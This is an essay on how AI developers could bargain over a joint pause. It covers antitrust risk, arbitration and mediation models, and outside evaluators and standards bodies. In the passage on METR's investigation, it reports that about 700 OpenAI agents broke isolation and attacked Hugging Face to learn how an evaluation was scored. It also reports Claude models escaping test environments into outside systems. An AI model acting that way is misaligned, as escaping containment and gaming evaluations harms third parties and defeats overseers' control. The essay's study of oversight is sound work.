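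Private arrangements carry more legal risk the more rivals can rely on each other's promises. To make a pause work, developers need to commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating. Each step would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Published conditional promises, such as Anthropic's, are harder to classify. A company that announces it will slow down if others do has not signed anything. If its rivals then announce the same thing, a court would have to decide whether they had reached an understanding or acted independently.

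### Is safety a defence?

The strongest legal argument against a joint pause comes from *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, which the society argued would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not justify restricting competition by claiming that it was too dangerous in that industry.

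Developers that say competitive pressure forces them to cut corners on safety make much the same claim as the engineers did. They could argue that their case differs because the engineers' clients could have insisted on good work, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason, especially if outsiders monitored the pause and a failed test triggered it. The risk to third parties is a stronger reason for Congress to change the law than for a court to depart from the 1978 decision.

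The decision is less of an obstacle to agreements on testing. A company can defend shared tests without arguing that there should be less competition. It can argue that the tests make its product better or help customers compare models, and courts already count both as benefits to competition.

The European Union has a similar rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint testing could plausibly meet these conditions. A pause would be harder to justify, since the companies would have to show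 that slowing development brings progress of another kind, such as safer products. An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the US government would need to issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to work together on safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent.

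Both could be right, because talking about safety methods is legally very different from agreeing to slow down. Lehane was defending talks that did not appear to concern a slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than a waiver for talks.

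Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was hostile to the idea. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption from competition law, because regulation could keep challengers out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. He described this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A slowdown would also make model releases less frequent, and he had praised their pace a month earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their near-weekly releases as a sign of health.

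The Justice Department has said less. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, would not comment directly on the developers' cooperation against Chinese copying, but said information-sharing in AI was "certainly something that we monitor". He was also open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He spoke months before the September talks, and there is no public record of either agency clearing or challenging them.

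The agencies could also issue guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies opened a joint public inquiry on the subject in 2026, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. Developers can also request a *business review*, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan in advance.

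Most of the competition experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred this route. They opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted guidance or prompt business reviews. One warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that the agencies should not trade competition for safety at all. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the survey is better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is among experts.

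Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim the companies agreed to slow development, which made the subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their main evidence is that the heads of the other companies publicly backed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They accept that any company may slow down on its own.

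The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement. Executives can endorse a rival's essay without promising anything, and the replies set no date or speed. But even a weak case costs money to defend and may force companies to hand over private messages, which gives executives a reason to say less to one another.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrower measure in July 2026. It would let companies share information and help one another against listed AI security risks, such as the theft or weaponisation of American models. A supporter quoted by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) also lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing,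 boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office.

The bill would therefore make some of the bargaining over disclosure easier. A developer could warn its rivals that a model had escaped its controls without having to ask whether the warning was legal. The one-page summary does not list pauses among the things companies could do, so a joint pause would probably remain as legally risky as before.

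Accounts of the bill's progress differ. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, cites one unnamed person who said that Congress had included the measure in the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. The Congressional Record, published by GovInfo, shows only that a senator filed the text as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, and that it then "was ordered to lie on the table". This makes an amendment available for a later vote but does not adopt it.

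The House had passed its own version of the defence bill. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed in July, and debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still pressing to add chip export rules to the final text. The carve-out was therefore not yet law, and its place in the final bill was uncertain. The stand-alone version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

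Developers could also lose some of their existing protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching competition law, but it expires on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk reports that the House's defence bill would extend it through 2035.

### What legal risk does to the bargain

Suppose developers A and B each face a one-in-ten chance of losing a lawsuit over a pause. If customers' losses from each developer come to 80, tripling raises the damages to 240, so the expected cost is 24 for each developer. Legal fees of 1 bring it to 25. (These are invented figures, like the payoffs.)

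| Outcome | A's payoff after legal costs | B's payoff after legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 30 | 10 |
| Both stop for the same six months | 45 | 5 |
| Each stops at a set capability level | 25 | 25 |

B now refuses the six-month stop, and A refuses the capability rule. Yet either pause is still worth 50 to the two together, while no deal is worth 40. A could get B to accept the six-month stop by paying it 10, which would leave A with 35 and B with 15. But paying a competitor to stop work would be strong evidence against both companies. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug maker can break competition law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper copy.

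A coin toss between the two pauses would give A and B the same averages, 35 and 15, without any payment. But the loser would then do better by withdrawing, and the other developer could not rely on a court to stop it, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. Legal risk therefore makes a promise less reliable as well as less valuable.

Some penalties are also legally risky. If several developers agreed to stop supplying a company that had broken its promise, a court might consider that a boycott, which would remain illegal even under the Banks–Schiff bill.

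A reluctant developer can also use legal uncertainty as an excuse. Its rivals can't easily tell whether its lawyers have objected or it just dislikes the terms. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made a similar point about threat-sharing in a release from Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026), saying that companies with legal protection "lose the excuse for staying silent". A developer that cited legal uncertainty but refused to ask for a business review would look less sincere.

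These problems give developers a reason to make their promises to someone other than a rival. Using a common auditor reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it, since the companies may still be coordinating through the auditor. A promise to a government official isn't automatically safe either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from officials gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices. Only a law, or an exemption based on one, would give developers firm protection.

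The White House accord that several developers signed in September fits this pattern. The signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Each company can meet these commitments without limiting what it sells, and the reported terms do not include a slowdown. Competition law may be one reason for that omission, but President Trump's opposition to slowing down would be enough to explain it.

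## What do arbitrators and mediators do to bargaining?

Rival developers that can't agree could ask a mediator to propose terms or an arbitrator to impose them. Much of the theory of arbitration comes from pay disputes between unions and public employers. *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain* (Farber and Katz, 1979) lists 16 American states that had binding arbitration for such disputes, usually in place of strikes.

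In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator may choose any terms. In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must pick one of the two unchanged. The economist Carl Stevens suggested the final-offer version in 1966, hoping the risk of losing outright would push the parties to settle before the arbitrator had to decide.

### The award becomes the no-deal outcome

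Suppose A and B agree that an arbitrator will divide the 100 if their talks fail. They then give up the right to fall back on 30 and 10. If both expect the arbitrator to give A 55 on average, their no-deal payoffs become 55 and 45.

Farber and Katz show that any change in the expected award moves the negotiated deal by the same amount. Nash's formula gives the same result. If the expected award to A rises from 55 to 65, A's no-deal payoff goes up by 10 and B's goes down by 10. Each change raises A's payoff from the deal by 5, for a total of 10.

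A would have got 60 by bargaining without an arbitrator. By agreeing to arbitration, A loses 5 if the talks would have succeeded anyway and gains 25 if they would have failed. A should accept only if it thinks the chance of failure is above one in six. B, the weaker developer, gains in both cases, so it has more reason to propose an arbitrator. A is likely to fight over who the arbitrator is and what instructions the arbitrator gets.

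The expected awards already add up to 100, so A and B gain nothing from a deal except certainty. Suppose the award to A follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) around 55 with a standard deviation of 5, which puts it between 50 and 60 about two-thirds of the time. If each developer would give up 1 point to avoid that uncertainty, A will accept 54 and B will let A have as much as 56. Farber and Katz's formula for the width of this range is

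½ × σ² × (*r*_A + *r*_B),

where σ is the standard deviation and *r* measures how much each party dislikes risk (0.08 for both in this example). If the standard deviation doubles to 10, each developer would give up 4 points, and the range grows to between 51 and 59.

The range of settlements both sides would accept can disappear if each side is too optimistic about the award. If A expects 57 and B expects A to get 53, A won't take less than 56 and B won't concede more than 54. Experience with the same arbitrator should bring their expectations closer, but it also makes the award easier to predict, which narrows the range again. Farber and Katz therefore advise against letting an arbitrator mediate first, because the arbitrator's hints about the likely award would remove the uncertainty that makes the parties settle.

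This pressure to settle is strongest for the party that dislikes risk more. If B would give up 3 points for certainty and A only 1, both would accept any deal that gives A between 54 and 58 points, and a deal in the middle gives A 56. Arbitrator bias would also be hard to detect. If arbitrators favoured leading developers by 10 points, voluntary deals would shift by 10 too, so comparing awards with voluntary deals wouldn't reveal the bias.

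Loss aversion can have a similar effect. In Shalev's formula, with a λ of 1 and the expected award as each side's reference point, A again accepts 54 and B again lets A have up to 56. But this only happens if the parties expect roughly what the arbitrator is likely to give them. If each feels entitled to 10 points more than that, almost any award is a loss, and so is any deal. A then holds out for nearly 55, B lets A have barely more than 55, and the range almost vanishes. In the full version of prospect theory, such a party might even prefer to gamble on the award.

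### Splitting the difference

Critics of conventional arbitration worried that it would have a *chilling effect*, discouraging concessions. Suppose A demands 80, B offers A 40, and the arbitrator always splits the difference. A gets 60. If A had lowered its demand to 70, it would have got only 55. Each point A concedes lowers its award by half a point, as with the regulator who imposed terms halfway between the last two offers. Both sides therefore do better to keep their positions extreme and wait for the award.

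The evidence on whether arbitrators behave like this is mixed. Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, found signs that they do split the difference. But Bloom also pointed out that an award can look like a compromise even if the arbitrator ignores the parties' demands. If both parties predict the arbitrator's view and place their demands on either side of it, the award will fall between them anyway.

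Bazerman and Farber found that awards respond to the parties' offers, but less when the offers are far apart. Arbitrators then rely more on the facts of the case. A demand for 100 may therefore influence the award less than a demand for 70, which limits what a party can gain by exaggerating.

### Choosing between two final offers

In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, so a party that asks for too much is likely to lose. Farber, in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980), worked out what the parties should offer if the arbitrator has its own view of the right award and picks whichever offer is closer. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, tested that assumption on practising arbitrators, who decided 25 hypothetical cases, and the results strongly supported it. The arbitrators' underlying views of a fair award were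 much the same in final-offer arbitration as in conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator can set any award.

Suppose both developers are risk-neutral and expect the arbitrator's view of A's share to be normally distributed around 55 with a standard deviation of 5. A wins if the arbitrator's view is above the midpoint of the two offers, so when the offers are equally far from 55, each side wins half the time. If A then asks for 1 point more, it gains an average of 0.5 points from the higher offer. But the midpoint also rises by half a point, which lowers A's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points and its expected share by about 4% of the gap between the offers. The gain and the loss balance when the gap is about 12.5 points, so A asks for about 61 and B offers A about 49.

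These offers are further apart than Stevens's idea might suggest, and greater uncertainty separates them more. Trainor, in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, derives the general result that each offer lies about 1.25 standard deviations from the expected award:

| Standard deviation of the arbitrator's view | Share A asks for | Share B offers A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 58.1 | 51.9 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 48.7 | 12.5 |
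| 10 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 25.1 |

In Farber's model, uncertainty widens the range of deals that risk-averse parties would accept, but it makes the award more extreme if they fail to agree. The more risk-averse party submits a more reasonable offer, so it wins more often but gains less when it wins.

Risk aversion also weakens the case for using final-offer arbitration to encourage deals. If A and B would each give up 1 point to avoid a conventional award, as before, they moderate their final offers to about 59 and 51. The final-offer award then varies less than a conventional one, so each would give up only about 0.7 points to avoid it, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. Using estimates of how real arbitrators behave, Bazerman and Farber also found that conventional arbitration left more room for a deal.

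### How often people fail to settle

The two systems are hard to compare in real disputes because the arbitrators and parties differ as well as the rules. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) solved this problem in the laboratory by drawing the arbitrator's "fair" awards from the same distribution under every system. They also included negotiations with no arbitrator, in which both sides lost everything if they failed to agree.

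In the experiment, disputes were much less common without an arbitrator than with one. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, so there was no evidence that it removes the chilling effect. Under conventional arbitration, participants settled more often when awards varied more, which fits Farber and Katz's theory if the participants disliked risk on average.

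Kritikos, in *The impact of compulsory arbitration on bargaining behavior*, found a more favourable result for final-offer arbitration. About 10 per cent of negotiations failed without an arbitrator, and about a third failed under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, the failure rate was only slightly higher than with no arbitrator, and the share of equal splits rose to 80 per cent, from less than half without arbitration. People who were unsure what an arbitrator would consider fair may have seen half as the safest final offer.

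The timing of the offers may explain some of the disagreement. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) studied bargainers with private information. Those who could keep negotiating after submitting their final offers failed to settle about as often as those under conventional arbitration. Bazerman and Farber report that settlements in real labour disputes are much more frequent under final-offer arbitration. But places that adopted it may differ from others in ways that also affect how often unions and employers agree.

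In all the experiments, disputes become more common when a conventional arbitrator is available. *Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* attributes this partly to the parties losing less from a dispute. If talks fail and there is no arbitrator, A and B lose 60 between them, but if an arbitrator divides the 100, they lose only its fees and whatever value its terms waste.

Arbitration can therefore be worthwhile even if it leads to more disputes. At Kritikos's failure rates, A and B would lose 6 on average without an arbitrator. With conventional arbitration, they would lose more only if each arbitrated case wasted over 18 of the 100. That could happen if the arbitrator knew little about AI. Farber and Katz note that the parties usually understand their own relationship better than an outsider does, which is why a good arbitration system should seldom have to produce an award.

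### What a mediator can do without power

A mediator doesn't change what happens if the parties reach no deal, but can still help when they hide how strong they are. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) model two states that may go to war and prove that a mediator can prevent conflict as often as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions.

Their model also fits developers whose prospects depend on secret, unreleased models. Suppose two developers have 100 to divide, and continuing to race would destroy 20 of it. Each has a 40 per cent chance of having a strong model, and only that developer knows whether it does. If both models are strong or both are weak, racing leaves each developer with 40. If only one is strong, racing leaves its owner with 60 and the other developer with 20.

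A developer with a strong model expects 52 from racing, so it turns down an equal split. A developer with a weak model would like others to think its model is strong. If neither developer reveals how strong its model is, even the best fixed split leaves a 40 per cent chance of a race.

Now each developer tells a mediator in private whether its model is strong. The mediator follows a rule that both know:

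| What the developers report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60 for the strong one and 40 for the weak one three times in four, and 50 each once in four |
| Both strong | Proposes 50 each three times in eight, and otherwise quits, so they race |

The mediator must sometimes quit, or every developer would claim to have a strong model. A developer with a weak model can get more from a weak rival by lying, but it risks a race with a strong rival that would leave it with a payoff of 20. Its expected payoff is 47 whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie.

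An arbitrator with the same information would always give a strong developer 57.5 against a weak one. A strong developer that knew its rival was weak would refuse 57.5, because racing would bring it 60. The mediator avoids this by sometimes proposing an equal split, which doesn't reveal to a strong developer whether its rival is weak or strong. The two are equally likely, so racing would bring the strong developer 50 on average, the same as the split, and it has no reason to refuse. On average, a strong developer still gets 57.5 against a weak one, the same as under arbitration.

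Both the mediator and the arbitrator leave a 10 per cent chance of a race. If the developers announced their strength to each other directly, the chance would be at least 13 per cent. A strong developer would then know when its rival was weak and would never accept less than 60. This would make lying more attractive, and to deter it, talks would have to fail more often when both developers claimed to be strong. In this example, mediation saves less than 1 point out of 100 on average.

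The proof requires the mediator to be unbiased and to keep what it hears secret. The mediator needs no money or inside knowledge of its own, but it must be able to commit to quitting even when a deal is still possible. This is probably the hardest condition to meet. A mediator whose reputation depends on getting agreements will be tempted to try again, and a developer that expects this can safely exaggerate its strength. Hörner and colleagues conclude that without a commitment to quit, a mediator may do no better than direct talks.

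How much a mediator helps also depends on what each side is hiding. In *Mediation and Peace*, one side's hidden strength affects what the other would get from a conflict. Hörner and colleagues note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found that a confidential mediator offers no advantage when each side hides only its own costs. In the earlier example of evaluation access, B hid what it would lose if A tested its model. A mediator may therefore be less useful in that dispute than in talks about a pause, where each developer wants to know how far ahead the other is.

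The World Trade Organization requires full transparency in communications between the parties to a dispute, which rules out mediation that depends on secrecy. A safety agreement that required developers to publish everything they told a mediator would also rule it out.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Global clothing brands and trade unions agreed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes it as an agreement to set up a safety programme for the country's textile workers. The brands didn't own the factories, so they promised to use their power as customers. According to the union federation IndustriALL, each brand had to make its suppliers repair dangerous buildings by fixed deadlines and to negotiate commercial terms that let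 the suppliers afford the work.

Article 5 of the Accord allowed a dispute to go to binding arbitration once the parties had met certain preconditions. The unions first used it in 2016. IndustriALL and a second federation, UNI Global Union, filed one case in July and another in October, each against a different brand, according to Apparel Resources' *Bangladesh court closes two landmark Accord arbitration cases*. The unions argued that the brands had neither made their factories remove hazards in time nor ensured that the factories could pay for the work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases, and a tribunal of three arbitrators heard them.

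On 4 September 2017, the tribunal rejected an initial objection that the claims were inadmissible, finding that the unions had met the preconditions. It planned hearings on the substance for the first half of 2018. Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* reports that the tribunal also kept the brands' names secret.

Both cases settled before those hearings. On 15 December 2017 the unions announced a settlement with one brand. They said it would provide substantial funds for repairs, but the exact terms are confidential. The other brand signed a settlement on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their written reply, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. That brand agreed to pay 2.3 million US dollars towards fixing the hazards. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million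 Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* called this one of the largest payments of its kind. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018 without deciding whether either brand had broken the Accord.

Covington presented the settlements as evidence that arbitration is "a real and effective means" to resolve such disputes. It had an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events supports the narrower claim that the prospect of a binding decision encouraged the brands to settle. Both paid only after the tribunal had accepted the cases and before it ruled. This fits Farber and Katz's theory that uncertainty about an award leads parties to settle. No tribunal had ever interpreted the Accord, so the award must have been hard to predict. The brands may also have wanted to avoid legal fees or an unfavourable judgment. Because the proceedings were secret, outsiders cannot tell how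 much each motive mattered.

The tribunal had to decide whether the brands had kept an existing promise, whereas the arbitrators in the pay disputes set new terms. Developers may find it easier to accept an arbitrator who rules on existing promises, because they have already agreed on the terms and the arbitrator can't stray far from them. But such an arbitrator can't help them choose between the six-month stop and the capability rule.

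The brands also faced claims from unions, which represented the people in danger and didn't compete with the brands. If only rival developers signed a pact, only they could bring claims under it, and a developer might hesitate to bring one because it had broken the same rule or feared a claim in return. The developers could avoid this problem by giving an outside body the right to bring claims.

Delay would be a greater problem for AI. About 18 months passed between the first filing and the second settlement. If a developer broke a six-month stop in its first week, a case that long would end about a year after the stop did.

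## Who could check or judge a deal among AI developers?

Suppose A and B have agreed to the six-month stop, and in the second month B suspects that A is still training. Someone has to find out what A's computers are doing. Someone must also have defined in advance what counts as training, because A may say it is only running a small experiment. If A and B still disagree, a third party has to decide whether A broke the agreement. If A did, someone has to penalize it.

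Checking and judging a deal among AI developers involves finding facts, setting standards, deciding disputes and punishing breaches. These jobs need different powers, and different bodies could do them. By December 2026, outsiders had begun to find facts inside AI companies, and three developers were planning a body to set standards.

### Embedded evaluators

In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The first team of evaluators at Anthropic, from the nonprofit METR, had started work by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

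Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

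Reviewers' right to publish was a sticking point in the talks, according to unnamed people cited in a Reuters story carried by CNA. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, and METR got the right to publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions.

METR may have had the stronger bargaining position. Amodei had already publicly promised embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors. Failing to reach a deal with a respected evaluator would have embarrassed Anthropic, while METR had no fee to lose. Under Nash's formula, METR would be expected to get good terms, but outsiders can't tell whether this is why Anthropic made concessions.

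Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture published a damaging review, it could lose both its fee and its other business with Anthropic.

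METR avoids most of this conflict. According to its *Featured Research*, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, and it could do little of its work without that.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the pilot study. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option", which apparently let them drop out without public notice. If four companies with good results stayed in such a study and a fifth with bad results left quietly, the industry would look safer to readers than it did to the evaluators. METR also sent participants a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek their approval.

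Anthropic admits evaluators voluntarily, so it can presumably also dismiss them. Suppose that dismissing METR would do Anthropic 10 units of harm through lost trust (the numbers are invented). Anthropic would then put up with a report that did 6 units of harm, but it might end the arrangement to prevent one that did 15. An evaluator in this position is most secure when it has little damaging to report. A fixed-term contract would help, as would a promise to let the evaluator explain its departure publicly.

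METR has so far been willing to criticise Anthropic. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research, and wrote in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. METR therefore had some influence over Anthropic's argument but no power over the model.

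Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators keep resident examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, whereas six people at an AI company will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The arrangements also differ legally, because bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

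OpenAI's progress is harder to see. METR lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but testing one model is far less than the lasting access Altman promised to match. It is unclear whether OpenAI had given anyone such access by December.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face is the best example so far of outsiders establishing what happened inside an AI developer. METR conducted it with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and published its report on 26 August.

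METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but explaining how the agents had organised themselves required OpenAI's own records.

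The investigators were limited to six days and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR got better terms from Anthropic two months later.

Such limits would do more damage in a dispute between rivals. If the investigators found evidence of a second breach while working through the seven questions, they might have no right to pursue it. Without access to the model, they couldn't rerun the events to test an explanation. The accused developer could also remove the passage that its rival most needed to read.

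OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because the public already knew about the attack and a refusal would have looked like a cover-up. But a developer that was secretly training during a pause could refuse an investigation with few consequences, because its rival would have only a suspicion. An agreement between developers would therefore have to give investigators a right of entry before any dispute arose.

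METR has proposed more demanding methods for investigating incidents, which Tom's Guide describes as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. On 14 October METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report on Anthropic would describe such limits.

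By October METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. An evaluator that has worked inside two rival companies could help both by checking whether each was keeping the same promise, without sharing either's secrets with the other.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Evaluators need an agreed rule to check against. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. He expected most of the money would have to come from the industry, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with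 Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had started talking before Amodei published his essay, according to unnamed people in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

FINRA does all four jobs. It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms, runs arbitration for their disputes, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The firms pay for it, but its power comes from federal law. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business, whereas an AI developer expelled by a voluntary body could go on selling its models.

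Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises a report in The Information based on unnamed sources.

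The companies then went ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The September reports describe only a plan. One news aggregator has claimed that SAFA already exists, but no known announcement from the companies supports this.

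李 lists four planned functions:

- support for outside testing of models before release
- rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- guidance on how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises
- accreditation of independent auditors.

The guidance on existing promises could matter most for commitments to pause. Anthropic's policy requires it to delay in some circumstances if there is strong evidence that its rivals have contained catastrophic risk. Each developer now decides for itself what counts as such evidence. A shared definition would make it harder for a developer to claim that the condition had not been met. But SAFA could only define a breach. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports do not set out any powers to enforce its rules.

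The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. Some group members doubt that CAISI has enough resources and want to supplement its tests, but SAFA and CAISI could duplicate each other's work.

If SAFA ran its own tests, it would not have to rely on what developers chose to show their auditors. But its staff, paid by the developers, would handle unreleased models from several rivals, so each developer would worry about leaks to the others. Accrediting auditors would be cheaper and would better separate rivals' models. However, a developer that could choose its own accredited auditor would have reason to pick a lenient one. SAFA could prevent that by assigning the auditors.

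Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to take part in the first evaluations. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability level set by SAFA. They would avoid the cost of testing for now but have little say over that level. Cohere's Aidan Gomez had already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Having developers outside the system would also weaken any pause that relied on SAFA's standards, because a strong one could keep training and win customers from the companies that stopped.

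SAFA's possible leaders also have ties to the bodies it would work with. According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Barnes could be advising a body that accredits her own organisation. The list is tentative, and the working group had not yet approached everyone on it.

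SAFA may also have competition. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes support for another body, Appia, which will turn international standards into specifications that outside assessors can check. If developers can choose between two sets of standards, a body with strict standards will have trouble keeping its members.

### The Frontier Model Forum

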